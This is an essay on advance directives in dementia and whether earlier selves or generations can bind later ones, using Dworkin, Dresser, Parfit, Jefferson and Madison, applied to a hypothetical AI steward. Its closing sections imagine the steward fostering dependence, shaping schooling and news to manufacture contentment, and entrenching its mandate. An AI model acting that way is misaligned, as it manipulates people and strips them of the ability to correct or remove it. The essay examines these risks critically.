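People can also lose power while keeping all their skills. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without any machine seizing control. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. A government that raised revenue from AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens much less and could more safely ignore them.

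Each step towards this could look sensible to the people taking it, since a company that kept its human staff on principle might lose to one that did not. The changes could also reinforce one another. AI companies could use their wealth to obtain favourable laws, while voters who objected would be getting their news and arguments from AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way. Even if the machines' owners were still in charge, that would be little comfort to everyone else, and owners who relied on machines for every decision might not stay in charge for long.

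The people in this account could be as wise as any earlier generation, but they would be like a clear-headed widow whose nephew controls her money. The remedy for her is to regain control of it. The nephew would be wrong to treat her lack of control as evidence that she cannot cope, because she has lost power over her money without losing the capacity to manage it.

Someone else has a reason to decide for a person only when that person has lost the capacity to decide, as Daniel has about the house, and only on that matter. But one loss can lead to another. If Ruth chose all his meals because it was quicker, he might find it hard to choose one himself after a year. Similarly, a parliament that approved whatever a steward proposed might eventually have no members left who knew how to write a budget.

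### A carer who causes the dependence

Alzheimer's disease gets worse, and no current treatment restores what it has destroyed, so Ruth is right to expect Daniel to make fewer decisions next year than this year, and to plan for it. A steward that planned for people in the same way could cause the decline it expected. People can relearn skills, as the Norwegian results suggest, and can teach them to children who never had them. A steward that took over a task because people had forgotten how to do it should therefore also train them to take it back. Lost power may be harder to recover than lost skill, because people usually need some power to demand more.

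The cause of the dependence also matters, because carers can make people helpless, whereas dementia is nobody's doing. Suppose Ruth gave Daniel sedatives to keep him quiet and then called in an assessor. He might well fail the test, and the drug's effect on his brain would count as a disturbance in its functioning. Hawkins and Charland say that assessors should test people under the most favourable conditions, which here means waiting for the drug to wear off. If a decision could not wait, someone other than Ruth should make it. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. A carer who makes someone incapable in order to take over is in much the same position.

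Most dependence on AI would probably arise more innocently, through companies selling useful things to people who wanted them. When a man stops practising a skill because a machine does it better, usually neither he nor the machine's maker has wronged anyone. But letting a machine take over one task, such as driving him to work, doesn't mean he has agreed to let it make other decisions, such as where he works.

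Whoever caused the dependence also cannot walk away from it. Ruth sedated her father, so she must keep him safe until he wakes up. A steward that had made itself indispensable would similarly have to keep the hospitals running while people learned to run them again. Causing more dependence would increase its duties without increasing its right to decide. This is easier to enforce against Ruth, because a court can replace her with Daniel's brother. If people had let every human alternative to the steward disappear, a court would have nobody to replace it with.

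## The contented patient and her past wishes: critical and experiential interests

When a person loses the capacity to make a decision, someone else has to make it and needs a standard for deciding. Suppose Daniel caught pneumonia and could not follow his doctor's explanation. Ruth could decide based on what he would have wanted when he was well, or on what would be good for him now. In most families, both standards lead to much the same decision. Philosophers have argued for more than thirty years about a case in which they conflict.

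### Margo

In 1991 Andrew Firlik wrote about Margo, a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he had met as a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and did not seem to remember people's names (Carter 2022, *Advance Directives*). Yet Firlik described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known" (quoted in Milford 2025, *Losing persons*).

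The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin posed this dilemma in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asked readers to suppose that years earlier, when she was fully competent, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. In a starker version, the directive asked for someone to kill her as soon and as painlessly as possible. Dworkin's view implies that if this Margo caught pneumonia, her doctors should withhold antibiotics, even though the drugs would probably cure it.

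Firlik reported that Margo was happy, but Dworkin invented her directive, and nobody knows what the real Margo would have written at forty.

### Dworkin's argument from Margo's own good

Dworkin divides a person's interests into two kinds. Experiential interests concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern living a life one judges to be good, beyond how it feels. The two can conflict, because friendships and projects that give a life meaning can also be painful, as *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* points out. A woman who nurses a dying friend for a year may hate most of it and still believe her life would have been worse if she had left him to strangers.

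Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, reconstructs Dworkin's argument about what is good for patients like Margo. Applied to her, it runs:

1. People have both experiential and critical interests.
2. Critical interests matter more to how well a person's life goes.
3. Events can satisfy or frustrate a critical interest without the person noticing, so the interest survives when she can no longer think about it.
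4. Margo can no longer form critical interests, so the only ones she has are those she formed earlier.
5. Her directive expresses one of them, that her life should not go on into dementia.
6. So it is best for Margo that her doctors let her die.

An example makes the claim that critical interests survive seem less strange. If a lifelong pacifist were in a permanent coma and his son sold the use of his name to an arms manufacturer, the father would never find out, but the son would still seem to have wronged him. Hershenov (2016) objects that Alzheimer's disease destroys critical interests along with the parts of the brain that produced them. On that view, it is hard to explain how the son wronged his father, except perhaps by saying that he wronged the man his father used to be.

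The pacifist is an easier case than Margo, though, because he no longer wants anything that conflicts with his old convictions.

### The separate argument from autonomy

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already argued that such directives bind, without using the distinction between two kinds of interest. He began by asking why anyone should respect other people's choices. One answer, the "evidentiary view", is that people usually know best what is good for them. Dworkin rejects it because the right to autonomy also covers choices that people know are bad for them. Smokers who wish they did not smoke may still smoke, and a patient may refuse treatment she needs so that someone else can have it. On his own "integrity view", autonomy protects the capacity to shape one's life by one's own values. His argument about directives then runs:

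1. The right to autonomy protects people's capacity to shape their whole lives by their own values.
2. How a life ends is part of its shape, so the right covers decisions about one's treatment after losing that capacity.
3. Only someone who still has the capacity can revoke such a decision.
4. Margo made her decision while she had the capacity, and lost it without changing her mind.
5. So respecting Margo's autonomy means following her directive.

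Precedent autonomy is the authority of a person's earlier competent decisions over their later treatment. Dworkin defends it with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If he needs blood after an accident and begs for it because he finds that he wants to live, Dworkin thinks his doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow, because he is entitled to change his mind. But if the accident has left him temporarily deranged when he begs, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy. The Witness wants the blood in both cases and would regret it in both, so the difference must be whether he was competent when he asked.

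Dworkin uses "competence" more broadly than English law does. The Mental Capacity Act tests one decision at a time, whereas he asks whether someone can still see particular decisions as part of a life organised around her values. In his view, a person with mild dementia whose choices are fairly stable and in character still has a right to autonomy. Someone else might know whether she would rather stay at home or move, yet lack that right.

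The arguments from Margo's good and from her autonomy support the same conclusion, but they depend on different facts. Precedent autonomy requires an actual decision about the circumstances the patient is now in. If Margo had been a proud, bookish woman who would probably have hated the thought of dementia but had made no such decision, there would be no exercise of autonomy to respect. Her critical interests would still count towards what is good for her. Dworkin says that the great majority of people with dementia are in this position. If she had instead refused treatment only to save other people money, believing that she would miss some happy years, autonomy would support following her directive even if it did her no good at all.

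### Dresser's objections

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a patient's directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life.

Her first objection is that a healthy woman who writes a directive does not know what dementia will be like for her or what treatments will exist by then. Emily Walsh, whom Carter discusses, adds that dementia transforms how people see themselves, which suggests that reading about it in advance could not fully prepare anyone.

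This weakens the argument about Margo's good more than the argument about her autonomy. Dworkin agrees that people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered, but the integrity view does not require them to be good judges. A couple who decide to have a first child don't know what it will be like either, and nobody takes that decision away from them. Hawkins also describes an invented patient, Rupina, who knew when she wrote her directive that some people with dementia are happy. She disliked the thought of her life ending that way, so telling her she might enjoy it would probably not have changed her mind.

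Dresser also doubts that most people live by a plan. Many take life one day at a time, and for them the line between critical and experiential interests is blurred. A man who goes fishing with his brother every Saturday may not know whether he does it for pleasure or because it is part of a good life. Plans also change. At eighteen, Carter sang and wrote songs for a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a music career, but gave up that belief after noticing how bad the songs were.

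Dworkin can accept much of this. He grants that some people largely waste their capacity to live by their values, but thinks the right to autonomy protects them anyway. Besides, a woman who took each day as it came would be unlikely to write a directive about how her life should end unless a solicitor suggested it.

Dresser's remaining objection, that the patient who needs the antibiotics has interests of her own, is harder to answer. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences* summarises Dresser's standard, under which carers should assess the interests the patient has now. Dresser goes further and calls it nonsense to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely damaged minds. This is hard to believe. If care workers filmed Margo on the toilet as a joke, she might not know or mind, but few people would say the workers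 had done nothing to her.

### Can a forgotten desire still be good for someone?

Hawkins argues for the importance of present interests using the case of Rupina, who has pneumonia, mostly enjoys her life and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. If they don't treat her, she will understand that she is in danger. Dworkin's view implies that withholding treatment is still best for her because it satisfies an old desire, although she no longer holds that desire and satisfying it would frighten her. Hawkins thinks it is best to give her the antibiotics.

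Hawkins considers several reasons why the old desire might still count. One is that a competent, autonomous adult formed it, but autonomous people sometimes get what they wanted and find themselves no better off, or even worse off, by their own standards. Another is that satisfying it would improve the shape of Rupina's life. Hawkins replies that improving a life considered as a whole is never, by itself, a reason to do something for a person's good. According to *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020), her own test is that nothing is good for someone unless it improves their experience or they value it at the time.

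This test has a drawback, because it seems to imply that selling the pacifist's name does not make things any worse for him. Anyone who finds that hard to accept will want to allow some exceptions, perhaps for people who no longer have any experiences or opinions. That exception would not cover Rupina, who has plenty of both.

Hawkins leaves open whether Rupina's doctors should treat her, since they may still have to follow the directive out of respect for her autonomy. But if Hawkins is right, kindness and respect conflict in these cases, which Dworkin had denied. Doctors who withheld antibiotics from Margo would have to admit that doing so was bad for her.

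### Jaworska and the capacity to value

One of Dworkin's arguments assumes that people at Margo's stage can no longer form critical interests, and the other assumes that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. Jaworska disputes both assumptions in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, what Dworkin calls the capacity for autonomy combines the ability to have genuine values with the ability to act on them in the confusing circumstances of real life. Alzheimer's disease can take away the ability to act while leaving the values. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) retells one of Jaworska's examples, in which a patient could not say what day it was, got lost on the way to the bathroom and remembered nothing new. She still wanted to volunteer as a research subject because she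 believed she should "help her fellow man".

Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. As Carter explains, people who value something think they are right to do so, their sense of self-worth depends on it, and it matters to them regardless of how it makes them feel. None of this is true of an ordinary craving for ice cream.

Past wishes take over much later on Jaworska's view than on Dworkin's, if at all. Dworkin would follow them once a person can no longer run her life by her own values. Jaworska thinks a person's present values keep their authority for as long as she has any, and that her surrogate should help her act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who once valued independence above all else and did not want doctors to prolong her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She no longer cares about independence but still values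 her family. Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes, whereas Jaworska would have doctors treat her so that she can keep seeing her family.

It isn't obvious that Margo herself still values anything in this sense. Sergeant counts her as valuing the things she enjoys and regularly pursues. This seems too generous, since a cat does both. It would be better evidence if Margo were ashamed of a careless painting, or insisted on finishing one for a friend on a day when painting gave her no pleasure.

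If a patient no longer cares about anything, her old directive may regain its force. *Remaining True to Ourselves* defends a view of this kind, on which a person's former values can matter only once she has lost the capacity to value, care or find meaning in things. The odd result is that doctors would treat Margo in the middle stage of her illness but might let her die later, when she was still happy sitting in the sun and had even less in common with the woman who signed the directive.

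### Replies from defenders of directives

Defenders of directives can question whether Margo's new values are really hers. Carter, making the best case for Dworkin before rejecting it, imagines expressing strange values while on a hallucinogenic drug. Nobody would want to be held to those values afterwards, and dementia, like the drug, alters the mind.

Karin Jongsma, whom Sergeant criticises, distinguishes losing values from choosing to change them. An athlete who can no longer run after an accident may decide to stop valuing running and develop other values. People with dementia do not choose what they forget, so the values they still express may not be the ones that matter most to them.

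Sergeant answers that people get many of their values from parents, schools and luck, and that what counts is whether they affirm those values. The example is Carl, a teacher who looked after his grandmother when she had dementia. He tells his doctor that he wants no life-extending care if he ever stops recognising his family. Then a car crash destroys his memories of her illness, and when someone reminds him of his instructions, he says they no longer reflect what he cares about. His doctor should go by what he says now, although he never chose to forget. This is a good reply to Jongsma, but it does not help Margo much. Unlike Margo, Carl can consider his old instructions and reject them, so Dworkin could agree that he has changed his mind while still in charge of his life.

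Other defenders appeal to their own ideals. Norman Cantor, as Byers describes him, has deliberately cultivated his personality and cares how people will remember it. For him, living with dementia, even contentedly, conflicts with his "personal vision of dignity". Because patients can spend a long time in the middle stage without developing an infection that doctors could leave untreated, Cantor argues that people should be able to specify a level of decline after which their carers would stop giving them food and water, with sedation to prevent distress. Stopping feeding remains controversial. Shelton and Geppert (2025), who have written on the limits of directives about food for patients with dementia, reject Paul Menzel's complaint that they missed the cases central to the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser.

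Jeff McMahan gives less weight to the interests of someone with late dementia because her mental life is less unified and has weaker links to her past and future. (Whether she is still the same person is a further question, about earlier and later selves.)

Byers thinks all these writers put too low a value on life with dementia, and she doubts that dementia spoils what came before it. If Margo had spent thirty years teaching children to read, her pupils would still be able to read after dementia left her painting the same picture every day. Dworkin likens a life to a story that needs a fitting end. That comparison may explain why some people dread dementia, but it doesn't show that a happy old age with dementia makes their earlier achievements worth less.

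### Authenticity instead of autonomy

Carter proposes replacing both of Dworkin's principles with a single question: what would Margo authentically prefer? Carter argues that Dworkin was in effect already asking this, but that he took an authentic life to be one with an overall coherence of character. Carter thinks most people cannot achieve such coherence and should not try. For example, therapists help survivors of sexual abuse build a new sense of themselves, and it would be absurd to call the result inauthentic.

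Carter adapts the philosopher John Christman's account, on which a preference is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. Margo can't reflect in this way, so whoever decides for her has to do it on her behalf. The decision-maker would start with her settled disposition (what she says, does and enjoys day after day), then imagine the present Margo with the ability to reflect and ask whether she would disown her contentment or her directive. The decision-maker would then choose what a reasonable person with her authentic preferences would choose.

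The imagined Margo still has dementia, because she has it in every situation she could actually be in. Carter agrees with Dworkin about the deranged Witness, whose case is different because his derangement is temporary. Since Margo is happy every day, Carter concludes that she would disown the directive and that her doctors should give her the antibiotics.

Directives still matter because Margo depends on other people's decisions, and a record of her views helps protect her from their whims. But Carter thinks directives should give reasons. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation partly to avoid living with dementia and partly because it would probably break her ribs for a very small chance of survival. Her happiness undermines the first reason but not the second, so her doctors should still not attempt it. Ruth would find Daniel's refusal of a feeding tube more useful if he had given his reasons.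 If he hated the idea of having a tube in his body, he probably still would, but if he simply did not want to live with dementia, his present enjoyment of life would count against following the refusal.

These are sensible answers, but the reasoning about Margo is shaky. Christman says that a person must be able to reflect without "constriction, pathology, or manipulation", and dementia is a pathology. Carter also admits that a Margo who could reflect might start to worry about the shape of her life, but dismisses this possibility because the actual Margo has no such worry. This in effect excludes the disputed question from Margo's imagined reflection. Her contentment is good evidence that she enjoys her life, but much weaker evidence of what she would say about her directive if she could understand it.

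Without this step, Carter's view is close to Dresser's. Carers would go by the patient's present interests, and follow her past instructions unless something suggested that her reasons for them no longer applied. This may be the best policy, but its defenders still have to explain why present interests should override a clear decision she made when competent.

### Changing the case

Suppose that Margo is terrified for most of the day and her nurses cannot calm her. Her directive and her present interests then both count against antibiotics, so Dworkin and Dresser have little to disagree about. Her suffering would be a reason to withhold treatment even if she had never written a directive. Hawkins defends treatment only for contented patients, and notes that many people with Alzheimer's disease are often afraid or anxious.

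Dworkin accepts that respect for autonomy requires Margo's doctors to refuse her antibiotics even if she is happy and begs for them. On his view, they might be unable to refuse, or have other good reasons to treat her, but treating her would still violate her autonomy. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* states the underlying principle that respect for autonomy does not require honouring desires that a person does not hold competently. But this removes only one reason for giving Margo what she asks for. A small child's plea for medicine is not autonomous either, and it would be deeply wrong to ignore it, although the child, unlike Margo, never signed a refusal. Margo was just as happy in the case where she said nothing, so anyone who changes their verdict when she begs for treatment cannot have based it on her happiness alone.

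A directive can also demand treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who calls himself a fighter and tells his doctors never to stop life-sustaining treatment. Suppose Margo wrote such a directive, and she is now in constant pain and keeps trying to pull out her drip. If her critical interests matter more than her experiential ones, her doctors should apparently restrain her hands and continue the treatment. Many people who would follow a refusal would hesitate to follow this demand. They may think that following a refusal only means leaving someone alone, whereas following this demand means hurting her. Or they may have favored following refusals because they believe life with dementia is hardly worth living, not because they gave directives much authority.

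A trivial wish tests a different part of the theory. Suppose Margo used to dress beautifully and once wrote that nobody should ever put her in a tracksuit, even if she developed dementia. She now has a soft purple one that she loves. She was competent when she wrote the instruction, foresaw the situation, and never changed her mind while she could. Almost nobody would take the tracksuit away. Dworkin could say that her clothes have nothing to do with the shape of her life. That is true for most people, but Cantor might say that his own clothes do matter to the shape of his life.

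So a directive's authority seems to depend on how much the wish meant to the person, as well as on whether she was competent. If that authority comes in degrees, a strong enough present interest could outweigh it, and a happy woman's interest in staying alive is very strong. Dworkin would answer that few wishes matter more than a wish about how one's life should end. Both the contented Margo's present interest and her past wish are therefore very important, and her doctors would wrong her in some way whichever they chose. Giving her the antibiotics still seems better, because she is the one who would lose the years.

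### Contentment under an AI steward

These philosophers were not writing about machines, but Dworkin's argument would give an AI steward little reason to hold healthy people to their past wishes. Such people can still run their own lives, even if AI has surpassed them. If they came to want something they had once rejected, they would have changed their minds, as the Jehovah's Witness does when, in his right mind, he begs for a blood transfusion.

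The difference between experiential and critical interests would still matter to people under an AI's stewardship. A steward that measured its success by how content people felt might take over the care of a dying man because the friend nursing him was tired and miserable, even though she might think nursing him was the most worthwhile thing she had ever done.

A steward could also misuse Carter's test. Nobody gave Margo Alzheimer's disease to make her contented, but a steward that could influence what people enjoyed might make them contented with almost anything, then cite their contentment as evidence of what they authentically wanted. Christman's requirement that reflection be free of manipulation would then be essential. It would also help if people had recorded their wishes before the steward could influence them.

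## Can an earlier self, or an earlier generation, bind a later one?

Dworkin's arguments about Margo, the contented patient with the old directive, work only if the woman who signed and the woman who paints are the same person. If dementia has replaced one with the other, the directive is an order from one woman about how doctors should treat another. Rebecca Dresser raised this objection in 1986. Allen Buchanan later called it the "slavery argument" and David DeGrazia the "someone-else problem", as Buford (2014) records in *Descendants and Advance Directives*. It runs:

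1. A later person is the same as an earlier one only if enough psychological links join them.
2. Severe dementia destroys most of those links.
3. So a patient with severe dementia is not the person who signed the directive.
4. Nobody may refuse life-saving treatment for somebody else just because she would not want it herself.
5. So the directive has no authority over the patient.

### Is the patient still the person who signed?

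The first premise comes mainly from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he starts from direct links between different times in a life, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a trait of character. Connectedness is the number and strength of these links, so it comes in degrees. Continuity requires only an unbroken chain of them. A man of eighty may remember nothing of a particular day when he was ten, but his memory is still continuous with the boy's if on every day since then he remembered the day before.

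Parfit thinks that personal identity consists in psychological links and the continuity of the body, with no further fact behind them. He compares people to nations. It may be unclear whether England survived the Norman Conquest as the same nation, but once we know how far its people and political system carried over, there is nothing left to find out. He therefore finds it natural to speak of a person's earlier and later selves. He also suggests that a morally important fact may matter less when it holds to a lesser degree. A convict who has changed almost completely since his crime might deserve less punishment, as a minor accomplice does. Parfit claims only that his view makes such conclusions more plausible.

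This helps the identity objection less than it seems to, because Alzheimer's disease usually progresses slowly. Daniel may forget yesterday's lunch, but he wakes up with nearly all of yesterday's character and habits, so the chain back to the man who wrote a directive at seventy-six may be unbroken, even though he has lost connectedness with that man. Anyone who insists that he is literally a new person must also accept that the old Daniel has died and that the new one is collecting someone else's pension.

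Dworkin holds that a person's identity survives even the most serious dementia, and wrote that if he was wrong he would have to abandon many of his conclusions. This is because deciding about one's own later treatment is an exercise of autonomy, whereas deciding about another person's for her own good is paternalism. DeGrazia adds that if we are essentially conscious minds, we can lose the abilities that make us persons, such as reasoning, and still exist.

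Both sides can draw on Parfit's own example of a binding instruction. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away, revocable only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he asks. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But his wife may think she made this promise to the young man she married, who no longer exists to release her. It would be like a promise she had made to a friend, now dead, to look after his children.

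So a surrogate might have to honor an earlier self's wishes because the later self is someone else. But if the middle-aged husband really is another man, the young one gave away land that would have belonged to the older one, and it is hard to see what entitled him to do that. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit envisages and that his world may be much harder to live in than he allows. If Margo's later self is also someone else, her directive would be even harder to justify, because it would give up another woman's life.

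### Rights over a successor

As a compromise, Buchanan (1988) argues in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* that permanent unconsciousness and severe dementia destroy some of the preconditions for being a person. On this view, there is no new person whose life doctors must weigh against the wishes of the person who signed the directive.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan and Dan Brock developed a defense of advance directives in 1990 that does not rely on personal identity. They argue that if the patient is a new person, letting someone else control her affairs would violate her rights. But if she is no longer a person, the one who signed the directive has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to her, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the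 body*, also defends directives without relying on identity, by appealing to people's posthumous rights over their own bodies.

The comparison with a corpse is weak in the most important respect, because a corpse feels nothing and Margo enjoys her days. A landlord can leave his house to someone in his will, but not the tenant living in it. The compromise works best for permanently unconscious patients, but their directives were never very controversial, because these patients have no present interests that could conflict with their old wishes. Margo does have present interests, since she talks, paints and has preferences. If she is a new person, Buchanan and Brock's own view implies that her doctors should ignore the directive.

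### Concern that fades

Jeff McMahan draws a more modest conclusion from the same facts. He accepts that Margo lives on through her illness, but thinks prudential concern, the special concern each of us has for our own past and future, should weaken as the psychological links weaken. The Margo who signed and the Margo who paints would then have only slight reason to have this concern for each other, and a conflict between their interests would be much like one between two people.

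McMahan nonetheless sides with the earlier Margo, because she was rational and autonomous and her part of the life was longer and more unified. He also doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in staying alive. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that his position is inconsistent. People often write directives out of concern for their own future, so if that concern should fade as the links between the earlier and later self weaken, so should the directive's authority.

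DeGrazia suggests that Margo could strengthen the concern by seeing dementia as a true stage in the story of her life. Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford entry, objects that this makes rational concern partly a matter of choice. A woman can't acquire a self-interested reason to care about a stranger by writing him into her autobiography. Jaworska would compare what is at stake for each self. A weak wish to die, perhaps to avoid complicating relations with relatives the patient hardly cared about, should give way to a substantial present interest in living. Even a serious wish to protect the story of one's life may have to give way, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well.

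It is more plausible that Daniel has less reason to care about his later self than that he becomes a different person. But if Daniel at fifty had little reason to care about the confused man he would be at eighty-two, he also had little prudential reason to save for that man's nursing, and most people would call him a fool for not saving. McMahan's defenders could say that Daniel should have saved anyway, out of ordinary decency towards someone who would depend on his decisions.

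### Can past interests guide present decisions?

Dresser's other objection from 1986 would apply even if everyone agreed that Margo was still the same person. It holds that a surrogate manages the patient's life from now on and cannot change the past. He may regret that some of her old interests went unfulfilled, but he has no reason to serve them now.

Some interests expire this way. A woman who longed for a certain doll at six gains nothing if her son buys it for her at seventy. Critical interests don't expire. The Stanford entry gives the example of a sailor whose friends can preserve his beautiful wooden boat for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thinks an interest in the character of one's whole life is similar, because what the doctors do today helps determine what that life was like.

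The reply shows that past interests can matter to a present decision, but not how much they matter. The dead sailor and the pacifist in his coma have no present wishes that could conflict with their old ones, but Margo does. Seana Shiffrin argues that a key point of autonomy is to let people control their own experience through their choices, which Margo can do as long as she can choose at all. Dworkin's defenders can answer that choosing by one's values matters far more than choosing what one happens to like. They would still have to admit that doctors who override Margo's present choices are overriding something that deserves protection.

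### When the later people are different people

Philosophers disagree about whether dementia replaces one person with another, but later generations certainly are different people. If people alive today give an AI steward its first instructions, almost everyone living under it in 2150 will be someone else. Precedent autonomy does not simply extend to this case, because on Dworkin's account the person who decides must be the same person who later lives with the decision.

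The boat example carries over better. People today can care whether human self-government lasts, and later generations could preserve it for the sake of those who cared. But varnishing a dead man's boat is a small burden, whereas preserving a form of government means telling living people how to run their lives.

The most famous argument against such instructions is in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from September 1789. Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take what it produces without owning it. Jefferson reasoned that if a man could burden his land with debts for ever, he could use up its income for several generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. He applied the same reasoning to a whole society, imagining that Louis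 XV's generation had borrowed money in Genoa to eat, drink and be merry, on condition that after nineteen years the French would pay more than 12 per cent interest for ever. He thought their successors would owe the Genoese nothing.

He even calculated how long an obligation could last. Using a French table of mortality, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded up to nineteen years. Beyond that, most of the people who had agreed to a debt would be gone. He concluded that every constitution and every law also expires after nineteen years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". (People live longer now, so the same calculation would give a longer term.)

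Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws does not leave the living as free as an expiry date would. The people cannot all assemble, factions take over their councils, and bribery corrupts their representatives, so a bad law can survive long after most people have stopped wanting it.

### What the dead can still claim

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that he agreed with much of the theory but thought it would often be unworkable. A government that had to be renewed every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age, create factions and risk a period with no government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would struggle violently over what should replace the old rules.

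Madison also argued on principle that some obligations should pass to later generations. Nature gave the living the earth only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and their improvements "form a charge against the living who take the benefit of them". If a nation borrows to repel a conquest that would have done harm for generations, the people spared that harm can fairly be asked to help repay the debt. But he thought the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced to them, and that few national burdens would pass that test.

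Madison argued that the living owe the dead something for the improvements they inherit, and he applied this to debts and other commitments that a legislature cannot revoke. Ilan Wurman's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, published by the Federalist Society, extends the argument to the United States Constitution. The difficulty, as with billing children for their upbringing, is that nobody asked Americans born in 1990 whether they wanted the Constitution on those terms. Even if they owe something for it, they might meet that obligation by maintaining good institutions of their own instead of keeping every clause.

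Madison based the authority of established constitutions and laws on tacit assent, which he inferred wherever people did not positively dissent. He pointed out that majority rule also needs something like it, since otherwise newcomers would not be bound by majority decisions they had not expressly accepted. But tacit assent supports whatever institutions are already in place, so it would support a human parliament while people lived under one, and an AI steward once they had got used to one.

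### Ulysses and his crew

A different defence compares adopting a constitution to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They have good reason to trust the earlier one, because he is the same man throughout, expects the song to cloud his judgement for a short time, and will probably thank them once the ship is out of earshot. Parfit makes an exception for such cases too, and doesn't think they require talk of successive selves.

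None of those reasons applies when a generation binds its grandchildren. The philosopher Jon Elster once took the comparison more seriously, but the historian Jens Arup Seip helped change his mind. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his book, also called *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes Seip's remark that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He notes that even Ulysses constrained others, since he put wax in the rowers' ears.

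Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can be reconciled with a founding convention that pre-empts later consent. According to a reader's notes on the paper, he answers that inherited rules can protect later generations' power to deliberate. This seems to be the best argument for letting earlier generations bind later ones. A rule requiring an election every four years restricts a government that would prefer to skip one, but without some such rule the voters could not remove it. The argument does not extend to founders who fix the state religion, since they make a decision for their successors instead of leaving them a working procedure for making it.

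### The self-government charter

Take an invented case. In 2035 people all over the world ratify a charter with one article, that human beings must always govern themselves. By 2150 almost everyone who voted for it is dead. Their descendants let an AI steward set taxes, judge lawsuits and choose where to build hospitals. It does this well, and nine people in ten say they are content. Then a historian finds the charter and asks why the steward is still in charge. (Jefferson, Madison and Elster were writing about human governments, so using their arguments here goes beyond anything they claimed.)

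The descendants can say that they are alive and the founders are not. Unlike Margo, they are mentally competent, so even Dworkin would let them change a decision they had made themselves, and this one was made by the founders. The founders knew nothing about them or about how well the steward would govern. It would also be odd to overrule the descendants in the name of self-government, since a people that may not choose its own form of government is only partly self-governing.

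A defender of the founders can reply that the charter is more like a rule about elections than a state religion, because it forbids one choice to protect all later ones. John Stuart Mill argued similarly that a man's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery. The founders also knew what self-government was like, whereas people who have never voted on anything may not.

This reply is persuasive against a permanent handover, but Jefferson's principle gives the same result without relying on the founders' authority. If the generation of 2035 cannot bind the generation of 2150, then the generation of 2150 cannot bind the generation of 2200. The descendants may let the steward govern them, but they may not give it a power that their children cannot take back. Its mandate should therefore lapse after a fixed term unless people renew it. A right to dismiss the steward would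 not be enough, for the reason Jefferson gave about repeal, especially if the steward controlled the news and the counting of votes. Some people must also keep learning how to run a country, because otherwise people could not realistically refuse to renew the mandate.

The tenth person, who is not content, has a separate complaint, because a minority in a democracy can hope to persuade enough people to become the majority. If nine people in ten hand over the government for good, they give away her chance of winning as well as their own.

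The founders might have more success binding the steward instead of their descendants. Suppose the AI's designers had it promise the founders never to govern, and suppose it can make promises. It would then be like the Russian's wife, because the descendants could not release it from a promise made to people who are dead. The promise would be easier to defend than the charter, because nobody has a right to be governed by a particular machine. But it would also protect less, since the descendants could build another machine that had made no such promise.

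### If the steward shaped their contentment

The descendants' case depends on how they came to be content. If they compared the steward with human governments, argued about it freely and decided that it did better, their contentment is a good reason to leave it in place until the next renewal. But suppose it designed their schools, left elections out of the history lessons and made sure that the few remaining town councils had only dull things to discuss. Their contentment would then be mostly a product of its own work, and a weak reason for letting it stay. (They might also have come to like it simply because they had no alternative, which raises the problem of adaptive preference.)

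Every generation shapes the tastes of the next. The founders would have taught children to value elections, and most of those children would have grown up content to vote. So influence alone cannot disqualify what the descendants want. It matters more whether the one who shaped the preference gains power from it, and whether people could hear the case against it. The steward in this version let nobody read the case for elections, whereas a school that teaches democracy can let its pupils read Plato's attack on it.

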